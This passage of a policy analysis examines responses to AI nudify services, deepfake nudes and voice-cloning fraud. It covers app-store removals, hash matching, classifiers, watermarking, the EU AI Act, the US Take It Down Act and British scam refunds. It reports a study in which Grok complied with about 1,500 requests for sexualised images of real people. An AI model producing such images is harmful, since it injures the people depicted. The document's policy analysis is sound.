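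App stores provide the clearest before-and-after evidence. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaigning research group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress a woman in a photograph. Both companies removed most of them. In March the Institute for Strategic Dialogue still found many such apps when it searched both stores for the usual terms, but by June the same searches found none.

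Searching an app store for "undress" no longer turns up nudify apps, but less obvious ones may remain. Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) describes an app that the stores listed as a companion chatbot while its advertisements offered fake nudes. The apps found in January together had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Those totals don't measure how much abuse was removed, because they may include people who used a photo editor for ordinary pictures.

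In June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that, according to Indicator, had placed thousands of nudify advertisements on Meta's services over the previous year and repeatedly evaded Meta's checks. Claims Journal's *Meta Sues Hong Kong Firm in Crackdown on Deepfake Nude Apps* (2025) reports that Meta also promised to tell other technology companies about the advertisements and accounts it removed.

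Advertising continued. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram from 10 September, and more than 25,000 over the whole year. That is about 63 a day before 10 September and at least 81 a day afterwards, even if the count ran to the end of December. The rise may reflect a more thorough search, since the counts include only the advertisements Indicator found, but there is no sign of a fall. The lawsuit may have stopped the company it named, but the other advertisers had little reason to change.

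San Francisco's city attorney also went to court, and announced in June 2025 that ten sites had shut down. There seems to be no published study of where their customers went. Indicator found that visits to the ten leading sites it tracked were 4 per cent higher in October than six months earlier. Those six months included the San Francisco closures, Meta's suit and the loss of the big deepfake site. Visits to one leading service were more than double its earlier monthly average. If the others had held steady, the total would have risen by more than 4 per cent, so some of them probably lost visitors. This is consistent with customers moving from weaker services to a stronger one, but does not prove it.

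### Do users move on or give up?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, made the most careful attempt to measure displacement. They counted weekly posts on three surviving forums from November 2024 to September 2025. They compared each deepfake section with a mix of the forum's other pornography sections, weighted to follow that section closely before May. The gap that opened afterwards was their estimate of the combined effect of the closure and the new law.

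On one forum, the deepfake section gained 737 more posts a week than the comparison predicted, and 111 more new contributors. On another, the section for AI-generated images gained 103 posts and 11 contributors, while sections for celebrities and older kinds of fake showed no significant change. A request board on the third forum gained 3,294 posts, but the statistical evidence for this increase is the weakest of the three because only nine comparison sections were suitable. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 per cent asked for a synthetic sexual image, and most appeared to concern private individuals such as classmates and co-workers.

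These results rule out a general collapse in activity, but displacement may explain less of the growth than the paper's title suggests. The rise on the first forum began in March, well before the closure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also report that the closed site had 48,734 posts over about seven years, fewer than 200 a week on average, so its users alone could hardly have produced 737 extra posts a week on one other forum. Generators were improving quickly at the time, which would have increased AI posts without affecting the other pornography sections in the comparison. The study therefore can't separate people who moved from people who would have started anyway. It also counts only forum posts, and customers of nudify services may behave differently.

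There is also some evidence that bans make these models harder to find. After a large model-sharing site banned likenesses of real people in 2025, journalists found that users had copied more than 5,000 of the models to another host, according to Ding and colleagues. That is equal to about one-seventh of the nearly 35,000 deepfake variants the Oxford team had counted. Others moved to private file-sharing, so the number that survived is probably far higher than 5,000. Medeiros and colleagues quote one forum user who was still looking for models of two celebrities.

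The same study suggests that people who lose a commercial one-click service and ask volunteers instead will usually get nothing. On an anonymous image forum, only 62 of 17,702 requests for pictures got a reply that supplied something. Some people learn to make the images themselves, though this takes more effort than using a service. Of 172 named users who posted synthetic images on the forum, 71 had started out in other roles, mostly chatting.

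Traffic figures give a rough idea of how much use would fall if nudify services were harder to find. About 25 per cent of visits to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's top ten sites came from unpaid search results, 16 per cent from links on other websites, 4 per cent from social media and 3 per cent from display advertising. More than half came directly, from people who typed the address or had saved it. If all the search results and links disappeared, and half of the people who used them gave up, visits would fall by about a fifth. The "half" is invented, and a planner would need a real estimate of it more than any other figure. The long-term effect might be larger, because many direct visitors presumably first arrived through a search or a link. Advertising may also matter more to a new service than to those in the top ten.

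A service's own decision caused one observed drop in promotion. In October 2025, the app mentioned most in the Reddit communities changed its terms so that it could cancel rewards and remove credits. Mentions fell sharply, and most of those that remained were complaints about lost credits. Medeiros and colleagues take this as evidence that action by a provider can work. The drop shows that promoters respond to rewards, but some users moved to rival apps. When another service disappeared, a customer complained about losing unused credits, and someone else replied with a referral link to an alternative.

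Closing one service at a time therefore seems likely to lose much of its effect. Several suppliers acting against many services at once should do better, because customers would have to search again, pay in an unfamiliar way and risk losing their money. Nobody has tested this. A useful trial would record visits, payments and victims' reports before and after a coordinated withdrawal, both for the targeted services and for those that suppliers left alone.

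### Private companies as censors

A payment company or web host that can cut off a nudify service can also cut off a lawful business. It can refuse a customer without a trial, and a seller of legal erotica may not find another supplier. Overcautious decisions hurt people such as sex workers, artists and sex educators, who tend to have little influence with banks. A supplier gains almost nothing by keeping a small, embarrassing customer, so it has a reason to drop one when in doubt.

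The model-sharing site shows how this can happen. It banned likenesses of real people in April 2025, lost its card payments in May, and then turned to cryptocurrency. Whatever the processor's reasons, the loss also affected people who used the site for lawful adult images. Hosts face a similar problem on a larger scale. The first of the forums that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied had about a million posts in the period, 7 per cent of them in its deepfake section. A host that cut off the forum would remove the other 93 per cent too. Much of that was also questionable, since popular sections reposted material from paid accounts, but a host can't judge a million posts one by one.

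American experience with sex advertising is also a reason for caution. Two large advertising sites closed in 2018 after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. According to research cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, the closures had no apparent effect on violence against women, and within months there were more advertisements and more visitors to offshore sites. The closures left lawful users worse off without providing the promised protection.

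Suppliers can best guard against overreach by choosing their targets narrowly. A service that advertises undressing people from photographs is easy to identify, and cutting it off does lawful users very little harm. General photo editors have many lawful uses, so suppliers should first ask the companies that make them to add the checks on uploads and results that large developers already use, and withdraw only if they refuse. A legislature can also take the decision away from the supplier by banning the service, as Britain and Minnesota have done. The supplier then applies a public rule that a court can review.

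Under other proposals, the supplier should give written reasons for cutting off a service, let the customer appeal to someone who did not make the decision, and publish how many services it cut off and how many it restored. It should also choose the least sweeping measure that works. An app store can remove one app, and a payment company can block one seller, while a host may take down everything on a site.

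These protections are harder to provide when suppliers need to act quickly. A nudify service that gets two weeks' warning can use the time to move to another supplier, so in obvious cases the appeal has to come after the withdrawal. This is tolerable if the appeal is quick and the category is narrow, but it would be much less tolerable for a bookshop or a dating site.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue wants suppliers to act together because a service can get around a ban by any one of them. Meta's promise to share what it removes is also a form of coordination. But coordination makes mistakes more serious, because a lawful business wrongly added to a shared list could lose its hosting, card payments and advertising on the same day. Whoever runs such a list would need to record who added each entry and why, and send corrections to every company that acted on a mistaken one.

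In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked payment companies to cut off the sellers of deepfake tools they knew about and to look for others. It is fairly easy to check afterwards whether a company acted on a specific complaint, but searching all its customers for suspicious ones gives a private company much more discretion. Appeals and published numbers matter most for these searches.

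## What platforms can block, label and remove

Even if the colleague finds a service that will make the fake nude, he still needs somewhere to post it. The social network he chooses can refuse the upload, label the picture as synthetic, or delete it after a complaint. The earlier the network acts, the fewer co-workers see the picture, but it has the least information about the picture before anyone complains.

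### Matching uploads against a list

Hash matching uses a program to turn each known abusive picture into a fingerprint. PDQ, a system that Meta released for anyone to use, shrinks the picture, takes 256 measurements of its broad patterns of light and dark, and records each as a 1 if it is above the median or a 0 if it is below. A trusted organisation keeps the list of fingerprints. When someone uploads a picture, the platform computes its fingerprint and counts the positions where it differs from each entry on the list. If any count is at or below a set threshold, the platform treats the upload as a copy.

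Suppose the threshold is 30. Saving a picture at lower quality might change 10 of the 256 positions, so the copy would still match. Two unrelated pictures should differ in about half the positions, or 128. If each position behaved like a coin toss, the count would very rarely fall below 100, and false matches at a threshold of 30 would be extremely rare. Real pictures often share a layout, such as a pale face against a dark wall, so false matches happen more often than that. A higher threshold catches copies that someone has altered more heavily, but it also catches more unrelated pictures.

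Some systems use a stricter fingerprint that changes completely if one pixel changes. It almost never matches the wrong picture, but it misses even a resized copy.

The British charity SWGfL runs StopNCII, a free service that lets adults have platforms check uploads for their own intimate images without showing the images to anyone. The person selects a picture on a phone or computer, which computes a digital fingerprint of it. Only the fingerprint goes to StopNCII, and it holds far too little information to rebuild the picture in any detail. StopNCII passes the fingerprint to the participating companies, which compare it with what people upload. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), a study of how platforms handle reports of intimate images, names Meta, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit and X among the participants.

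StopNCII works best for someone whose former partner threatens to post a real intimate photograph, because she may still have a copy and can add its fingerprint to the list before anyone else sees it. The woman in the portrait can't list the fake in advance, because it didn't exist until her colleague made it. Her first copy is her friend's screenshot, which she would have to crop to just the picture. Participating platforms could then block re-posts, but not a second fake made from the same portrait, because its fingerprint would probably differ from the first one's as much as an unrelated picture's would.

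### Judging a picture nobody has reported

To block a harmful picture the first time someone posts it, a platform has to judge the picture itself, usually with a classifier. A developer cleaning training data can throw out a million innocent pictures without much harm, but a platform that blocked a million innocent posts would soon lose its users.

Suppose a network receives 10 million pictures a day, 1,000 of them intimate images posted without consent, and each human reviewer can check 420 flagged pictures in a working day. The table shows one classifier at three settings, with invented error rates.

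| Setting | Abusive pictures caught | Innocent pictures flagged | Share of flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% | 240 |
| Middle: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 800 | about 10,000 | 7% | 26 |
| Strict: catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 500 | about 1,000 | 33% | 4 |

Even at the strict setting, two in three flags are wrong, because there are almost 10,000 innocent pictures for each abusive one. The network can catch more abusive pictures if it pays more reviewers, so how many it misses depends partly on how much it chooses to spend.

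*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) gives a real example of the same problem. The researchers collected two million public conversations with Grok on X between 19 February and 27 March 2026, and examined about 50,000 in which Grok produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where somebody asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok complied. After adding human annotation, the researchers put the number at about 1,500. If the difference is due to the model's false flags, more than two in five of its flags were wrong, although it wrongly flagged only about one in forty of the other conversations. Abusive images were far more common in this sample than they would be among ordinary uploads.

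The 1,500 cases made up 3 per cent of the image conversations and continued throughout the five weeks, so X's January restrictions had not ended the practice. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found a much higher share, 65 per cent, in early January, but it used a much broader definition. The 3 per cent may be slightly low because the model could not retrieve the pictures from another 1,436 conversations, and X or the users may have deleted some of those pictures because they were abusive.

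Only 42 per cent of the abusive requests asked Grok to remove clothing or increase nudity. Others asked for a more revealing picture, a sexualised outfit, a different pose or a more transparent fabric, and some requests combined several of these. A filter that detects only nudity would probably miss many of the resulting images. People also often made a series of small edits, each a fairly mild change from the one before, so Fontana and colleagues recommend safeguards that cover the whole conversation. On X, Grok's reply is a public post, so the company has no separate upload step at which to catch images the generator let through.

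The classifier cannot determine whether the person shown consented, whatever its settings. A platform can avoid the question by banning all nudity, but this restricts artists and sex educators. A platform that allows adult material has to distinguish a consenting performer from a woman whose colleague made a fake of her, and the two pictures may look alike. It could ask uploaders for evidence of consent, but performers would then have to trust it with their identity documents.

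### Marks, provenance data and labels

A platform has more evidence that a picture is synthetic if the company that runs the generator marks its output. One method attaches provenance data, a signed record of which tool made or edited the file. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the record since it was signed. Content Credentials is the best-known format. The record is stored alongside the picture in the file, so it is missing from screenshots and from copies uploaded to services that strip such data.

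A watermark changes the picture itself, too slightly for a viewer to notice. In a simple version, the generator uses a secret key to choose 100,000 pixels, brightens half of them by one step on a 256-step scale, and darkens the other half by one step. Anyone with the key can then compare the average brightness of the two halves. In an unmarked photograph, the averages might differ by 0.3 of a step through chance. In a marked one they differ by about 2 steps, which is too much to be chance. If someone crops away three-quarters of the picture and compression halves the brightness changes in the remaining pixels, the difference falls to 1 step, while chance alone now produces about 0.6, so the test is no longer reliable. Commercial watermarks use sturdier patterns, but making a mark more likely to survive editing still makes it easier to see.

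Viewers can't see the mark unless the platform displays a label. The generator has to add the mark, the mark has to survive, the platform has to look for it and display the label, and the viewer has to notice the label. If each of these five steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, viewers notice a label on about one synthetic picture in three.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, so that others can detect it. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a newsletter on AI law, quotes the requirement that the method be effective, robust, reliable and able to work with other systems, as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Providers that break the rule can be fined up to 15 million euros or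 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. The grace period has only just ended, so there is no record yet of how well the rule works.

Deployers have a separate duty to tell people when they are seeing a deepfake. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* also mentions a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to help show that they comply. The colleague would not have to disclose the deepfake, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Article 50 also does not require a social network that merely hosts the picture to read the mark or display a label. A legislature that wanted viewers to see the labels would have to add that requirement.

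One objection to the marking rule is that it mainly reaches people who weren't going to deceive anyone. A nudify operator doesn't want to mark its pictures, and someone running an open-weight model at home can usually switch the mark off. The rule works better against casual misuse of mainstream products. The Grok images of January, for example, came from a large company's own system, and a regulator can find and fine such a provider.

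Incomplete marking could also make unmarked fakes more convincing, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Suppose a voter sees 100 political clips, 10 of them fake, and the platform labels 6 of the fakes. Only 4 of the 94 unlabelled clips are fake, so the voter has reason to trust unlabelled clips more than before. But those 4 probably come from the people who tried hardest to deceive. The voter is still better off overall, as long as nobody tells her that a missing label means a clip is real.

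Article 50 exempts tools that assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the original. Without this exemption, nearly every phone photograph might need a mark, and labels would soon become meaningless. But a small edit can change what a photograph appears to prove, so somebody has to decide which edits count as standard.

A label would not prevent most of the injury to the woman in the portrait. But Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) found in *There is nothing fake about the harm* that victims worried others would think the pictures were real, and had to prove that they were not. A reliable label could help her prove this, for example in a meeting with her manager.

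The mark may be more useful to platforms than to viewers. A platform that allows adult material could hold back any marked sexual picture of a recognisable person until the poster shows that the person consented. Abuse would make up a much larger share of these pictures than of all uploads, so a few reviewers could check them. Pictures from generators that don't mark their output would still get through.

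### The right to have a picture removed

In the United States, the woman's right to demand removal comes from the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them on request. The Act is separate from the similarly named reporting service for minors. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a briefing for legislators, explains the details.

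The removal duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and either mainly provide a forum for what users post or regularly publish or host nonconsensual intimate images. The Act exempts email services, internet access providers, and sites that mostly publish material they have chosen themselves, such as a newspaper with a comment section. The colleague's social network is covered. If he had used the company's internal chat system instead, the Act would probably not have applied, because that system does not serve the public.

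The woman, or somebody she authorises, must make the request in writing. It must identify the picture, give the platform enough information to find it, and include her signature and contact details. It must also briefly state her good-faith belief that the picture was published without her consent, with any information that would help the platform check this. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

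That phrase probably lets a platform do little. A strict fingerprint finds only identical copies, and a platform could argue that a resized or cropped version is not identical. Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* says more generally that the Act's ambiguities leave companies to choose between the minimum and a serious effort. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency that enforces the removal duty, suggests in its guidance to businesses that platforms use hashing to stop a removed picture from reappearing, and share the fingerprints with StopNCII, or with the minors' service if the person shown is under 18. It also wants every request to have a tracking number. But much of this is advice, and a platform that ignored it might still be within the law.

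The Act is also ambiguous about whether platforms must remove deepfakes, which could matter even more. Its criminal section treats real intimate images and "digital forgeries" separately, while its removal section mentions only intimate depictions. The Congressional Research Service noted that a court might therefore read the removal duty as excluding deepfakes. It also gave reasons for the opposite reading, including that the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate depiction. The FTC says in its guidance that the duty covers both real images and deepfakes.

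### Enforcement since May 2026

Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up their removal process. Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman sent reminders to fifteen companies, including Meta, TikTok, X, Apple and Discord. On 19 May, the FTC (2026) announced a website where people can complain about a platform that has ignored a valid request or offers no way to submit one. Penalties can reach 53,088 dollars per violation. If a court counted each ignored request as a separate violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 of them could owe 53 million dollars.

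On 20 May the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen companies that offer nudify tools. The letter (FTC, 2026) says that staff have reason to believe the recipient is a covered platform with no removal process. It asks the company to explain within 48 hours how it will comply, but adds that the letter is not a formal finding.

A removal form on a nudify site would not help the woman much, because she does not know which service her colleague used and can hardly identify a picture stored in his private account. Still, the FTC can more easily pursue a nudify operator that has to publish a contact point and answer complaints, and it has a simple case to bring if the operator ignores the letter.

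As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have sued over the removal duty. In September it published a consumer alert, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to the complaints site if 48 hours pass without an answer. The Act does not require platforms to disclose how many requests they receive or how they handle them, so outsiders have little information for checking whether platforms meet the deadline. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* calls on companies to publish the figures voluntarily.

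### What platforms did with earlier reports

A 2024 test shows how much a legal duty can matter. Researchers reported nude deepfakes on X, some as nonconsensual nudity and others as copyright violations. According to Fontana and colleagues' summary, X quickly removed the images reported for copyright but removed none of those reported as nudity within three weeks. X evidently had the staff and software to delete images quickly. American copyright law had for decades exposed platforms to damages if they ignored a valid notice, but no comparable federal rule yet covered intimate images. The test covered only one platform and the law has since changed, so it cannot show how X behaves now. There seems to be no published repeat of the test since the 48-hour limit took effect.

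Older evidence from victims suggests that the problem went beyond X. In a 2022 study by the British domestic abuse charity Refuge, which Harlan and colleagues cite, more than half of those who had reported intimate image abuse received no response from the platform, and 41 per cent had reported the same content more than three times. People who come to a charity for help may have had worse experiences than other victims.

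Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026, mostly before the deadline. None of the seven gave a clear timeline for a decision or a way to ask follow-up questions. X promised to respond after "a few days". On TikTok and X, the reported picture disappeared from the reporter's feed but stayed visible to everyone else, which is almost no help to the woman in the portrait.

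The categories in reporting menus also caused problems. Facebook and Instagram put intimate images under headings such as bullying or adult content, while Reddit named the abuse and the new law at the top level of its menu. One Snapchat option referred to leaked nudes, which might confuse someone who had never taken a nude photo. A person who repeatedly searches for her own picture to report it may also raise its ranking in search results and recommendations.

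Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* checked 16 apps and sites three times in the week before the 19 May deadline, and found a way to report synthetic intimate images on all but Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to reach without an account or did not mention deepfakes. Indicator also describes a review by Rachel Keels, a Cornell Tech student, who found that ads for paid removal services can push the free official forms down the search results. Indicator did not test what happens after someone submits a request.

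### False notices

Anyone can fill in a removal form, including someone who wants a lawful picture gone. The Act pushes platforms to agree, because a platform may face a penalty for wrongly keeping a picture but is immune if it wrongly removes one in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries most about trans people, sex workers who post their own images, and political speech the administration dislikes. President Trump has told Congress that he would use the law for himself. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the American helpline for victims of intimate image abuse, similarly objects that the Act has no safeguards against false complaints and that people whose lawful posts disappear may have no recourse.

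The Act limits some of this abuse by requiring the person to sign the request, give contact details and identify an intimate image. A satirical clip of a clothed politician is therefore outside its scope, but a hurried moderator might still remove it, and the politician's opponent may not get it restored before the vote.

Harlan and colleagues would accept more mistaken removals in exchange for speed. They want platforms to take down a reported picture at once, check the claim afterwards, and restore the picture if the claim fails. One of the three, Cailin Crockett, has advised StopNCII and the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, so they approach the question from the victims' side. To see when their rule would reduce harm, suppose that leaving a genuine abuse image up for two days does nine times as much harm as hiding a lawful picture for two days. Hiding first then does less harm overall whenever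 more than one report in ten is genuine. If the harms were equal, more than half the reports would have to be genuine. In an organised campaign of false reports against one performer, the share of genuine reports could fall below either threshold, so a platform should be able to suspend the rule when dozens of reports arrive against the same account.

The calculation also assumes that platforms restore lawful pictures, which depends on an appeal process that the Act does not require. An appeal would take the platform some time to review and do very little harm to genuine victims, provided the picture stayed hidden while a person looked at it. Published figures on requests, removals and reversals would show how often false notices occur, which is now mostly guesswork.

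False entries can also get into a list of fingerprints. StopNCII never receives the picture, so it cannot tell whether a fingerprint belongs to an intimate image or an embarrassing news photograph. Platforms can catch false entries by having someone look at the first match before deleting anything. The victim loses a little privacy, but only after someone has posted the picture.

### Encrypted messages

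If the colleague had sent the picture through an end-to-end encrypted chat, only the sender's and recipients' devices could have displayed it, so the company could not have run a classifier on its servers, compared fingerprints or searched for copies. Indicator notes that a lot of synthetic intimate imagery circulates in private groups and disappearing messages, where the person shown cannot find it to report it.

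The Take It Down Act exempts email but not messaging, and the FTC lists messaging among the services the Act may cover. Some fear that companies will weaken or abandon encryption to be sure of complying. Companies could reasonably argue that the Act does not require this, because they have to make only "reasonable" efforts to find "known" copies, and a company that cannot read its users' messages does not know what is in them. No court has yet ruled on this argument.

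Some measures don't change the encryption. When a group member reports a message, the company receives a readable copy and can act against the sender's account. It can also limit how widely a file can be forwarded. In principle, the app could go further and compare each picture with a list on the sender's phone before encrypting it. The objection is that whoever controls the list could add other things, such as a protest leaflet, and users couldn't tell.

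In 2026, Instagram decided to remove end-to-end encryption from its messages. Harlan and colleagues expect that this will allow more abusive images to be reported and removed. They also point out that someone fleeing a violent partner may depend on encrypted messages to plan the escape, so removing encryption can put some victims of abuse at risk while protecting others.

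## Voice cloning and impersonation fraud: who bears the loss

A platform can still do the victim of a fake picture some good by deleting it days after it was posted. A phone scam that uses a cloned voice does its damage within the hour and usually leaves nothing to delete. A bank can sometimes stop the payment, but if it doesn't, somebody has to bear the loss.

### Two frauds, step by step

In the Hong Kong case mentioned earlier, criminals took 25.6 million dollars from the local office of Arup, a British engineering company, in January 2024. An employee received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain (some accounts say the chief executive). The employee suspected fraud until a video meeting in which the finance chief and several colleagues were all fake. Hong Kong police said the criminals had made the fakes from publicly available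 footage. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts and only then checked with head office.

Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023 that she had answered a call and heard what sounded like her fifteen-year-old daughter sobbing. A man then demanded a million dollars, and later lowered the demand to $50,000 in cash. Other mothers nearby called the emergency services and DeStefano's husband, who found the girl safe, so DeStefano paid nothing. Nobody has established how the caller produced the voice. This is often unknown because families seldom have a recording, and counts of cloned-voice fraud depend largely on what victims believe they heard.

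| Step | Arup | DeStefano | Who could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source audio | Public footage of executives | Unknown | The person recorded, at the price of staying silent in public |
| Cloning | Fake faces and voices | A clone, if DeStefano is right | The voice-cloning company |
| Contact | A message, then a video meeting | A call from an unknown number | Telephone and meeting companies; for scam advertisements, the platform |
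| Persuasion | Familiar colleagues who all agreed | Sobbing and threats | The person deceived, or someone standing nearby |
| Payment | 15 bank transfers | Cash, to be handed over | An employer's second signature; the sending bank, unless it is cash |
| Movement of the money | Five accounts | Collection in person | The receiving banks |

### Consent checks at voice-cloning companies

A company that sells voice cloning can check for consent in several ways. The weakest is a box that users tick to declare that they have the right to copy the voice. A stronger check requires the speaker to read out a sentence the company has just chosen, then compares that recording with the samples the user uploaded. A fraudster with only old clips of someone's daughter would fail, because the clips would not contain that sentence. Some companies also refuse to copy famous voices. This helps against fake politicians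 but does not protect a finance chief or a teenager, whose voices will not be on the list.

In March 2025 the American testing organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Four of them let testers clone a voice from a publicly available recording after simply declaring that they had the right to do so. The other two made this harder while selling much the same service, so the four could presumably have done more. Six products is a small sample, and some of the companies may have tightened their checks since.

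Requiring a spoken sentence shuts out patients who have already lost the ability to speak and have only old recordings, although a company could let a clinic vouch for them. The requirement also protects few people if only one company adopts it, because an offender can switch to a less careful company or an open-weight model, as with fake nudes.

Consumer Reports has asked the FTC to make companies take reasonable steps to keep their products from being used for impersonation. It compares this to data security, where by its count the FTC had spent nineteen years holding companies to a duty to protect customers from outside attackers. The comparison is fair, because a company with reasonable security has not broken that duty just because an attacker got in, and a voice-cloning company could have the same defence. People would argue about what counts as reasonable, but a company would find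 it hard to call a check unreasonable if its competitors already used it.

### Robocalls and advertisements

American rules on automated calls now cover generated voices. In January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received a recorded call in a clone of President Biden's voice, discouraging them from voting in the state's primary. The next month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, ruled that a generated voice is "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers generally need the recipient's consent in advance. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and the telephone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million.

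The ruling is useful against mass calling, where a telephone company can see a burst of traffic from one customer, but much less so in a case like DeStefano's. Her caller was already committing a crime, so a consent rule was unlikely to deter him. He also called one person and spoke to her, so there was no burst to notice. American telephone companies must also digitally sign calls to vouch for the caller's number, where their networks allow it. That can expose a forged number, but the call to DeStefano simply came from a number she did not know.

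The FTC's impersonation rule targets the fraudster. Since 2024 it has forbidden people to pose as a government body or a business, which would cover someone posing as a company's finance chief but not someone posing as a victim's daughter. When the FTC issued the rule, it also sought comment on extending it. The FTC's *Proposed Amendments to Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* would have covered impersonation of individuals, changed the rule's title to match and made some parties other than the impersonator liable. The agency held a hearing on 17 January 2025, according to Truth in Advertising's *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*. It does not appear to have adopted the proposal, since the rule still had its old title in September 2026.

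On 24 September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on how platforms' advertising systems may help impersonation scams. An advertiser pays for clicks or sales, and the platform shows the advertisement to a trial audience, notes who responds and looks for more people like them. If the advertisement is a fake clip of a celebrity recommending an investment, the same process finds more people likely to believe it, and the platform earns money from each click or sale. Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the complaint that companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk".

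The privacy group EPIC replied on 30 November. It wants platforms to verify who is buying these optimisation services, refuse to sell them to confirmed impersonators, give consumers some information about advertisers and keep records of the advertisements they sell. It also cites FTC data in which Americans reported losing 3.5 billion dollars to impersonation scams in 2025. That total covers every kind of impersonation, most of which needs no AI.

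Google told WSB-TV (2026) that it had caught over 99 per cent of rule-breaking advertisements before anyone saw them. That percentage can only include advertisements that Google eventually recognised as breaking its rules, and if advertisers submitted a billion of them, 1 per cent would be 10 million. At the time of that report, the FTC had brought no case against Google or Meta over scams. The 2024 rule took a little over two years from the first request for comment, and at that pace a new rule on advertising would arrive towards the end of 2028.

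### Delaying the payment

Suppose the father from the earlier invented case believes the voice and opens his banking app. His bank is now the last party that can stop the payment. Since October 2024, British banks with good reason to suspect fraud have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual. That is usually enough time for the victim to discover that the emergency was invented, because the daughter will probably ring or come home.

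Choosing which payments to hold is difficult. Scams took about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, in the year after October 2024. Suppose a bank's software catches 80 per cent of scam money and wrongly holds 1 per cent of everything else. For every £1 million sent, it stops £93 of scam money and delays about £10,000 of legitimate payments, or more than £100 for each £1 of scam money stopped. Cutting the rate of wrongful holds to 0.1 per cent would lower that ratio to about 11 to 1.

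This is why banks have moved towards checks tailored to the customer, the amount and the type of scam. Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms and interviewed many of them for its *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the British payments regulator commissioned. Firms described using more specific warnings, outside risk-scoring services, and specialist staff who talk to customers, which they call "breaking the spell". The extra delays seem to fall mostly on riskier payments, such as those sent abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and use of Faster Payments has kept growing.

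A customer who still believes the scammer may insist on paying. In Singapore, a 2025 Act lets the police order banks to restrict a customer's account when the police believe the customer is about to pay a scammer and cannot be persuaded not to. An order lasts 30 days and the police can renew it. This protects people who don't respond to warnings, but it also takes away adults' control of their own money when they have done nothing wrong, and the police will sometimes be mistaken.

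After the money has left, the receiving bank can still freeze it, but it has to act quickly because criminals move the money on through "mule" accounts opened or lent by other people. Under the British rules described below, the sending firm recovered only 16 per cent of the money in eligible claims. In Arup's case, a receiving bank might have asked why an account was suddenly taking in millions.

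### Britain's refund rule

In an authorised push payment scam, the scammer deceives the victim into making the transfer. Banks had to refund payments a customer had not authorised, but they long treated these transfers as the customer's own decision. From 2019 many large British banks followed a voluntary refund code, and in 2023 its members repaid 68 per cent of their customers' losses, while other firms repaid 17 per cent. In October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds compulsory.

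The rule covers transfers within the UK by individuals, very small businesses and small charities, through Faster Payments or the system for large same-day payments. The customer's own firm must normally repay within five business days and can reclaim half from the firm that received the money. It can deduct up to £100 per claim and does not have to repay more than £85,000. It can refuse a customer who failed to take enough care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning, but not one whose vulnerability made the scam materially harder to resist.

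If the father sent £5,000 to the caller's account, he would get back at least £4,900, and the two firms would each pay at least £2,450. He would get nothing under the rule if he sent the money abroad, bought cryptocurrency or handed over cash, which is what DeStefano's caller wanted. Arup was far too large to qualify, and even a tiny firm that lost as much would have recovered less than 0.5 per cent of the money.

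The latest figures from the PSR (2026) show that firms repaid £316 million in the 18 months to the end of March 2026, or 88 per cent of the money lost in eligible claims. Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were eligible. The rest failed for reasons such as being an ordinary dispute with a seller. Frontier reports a lower rate, 65 per cent, because it divides refunds by all scam losses over Faster Payments, including many that the rule does not cover.

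Losses are still large. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reports that push payment scams took £576.4 million in 2025, up 19 per cent, and that Britain was the only country to require refunds for them. In the first half of 2026 the losses were £316 million, up 22 per cent, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). (It is a coincidence that this equals the sum repaid.)

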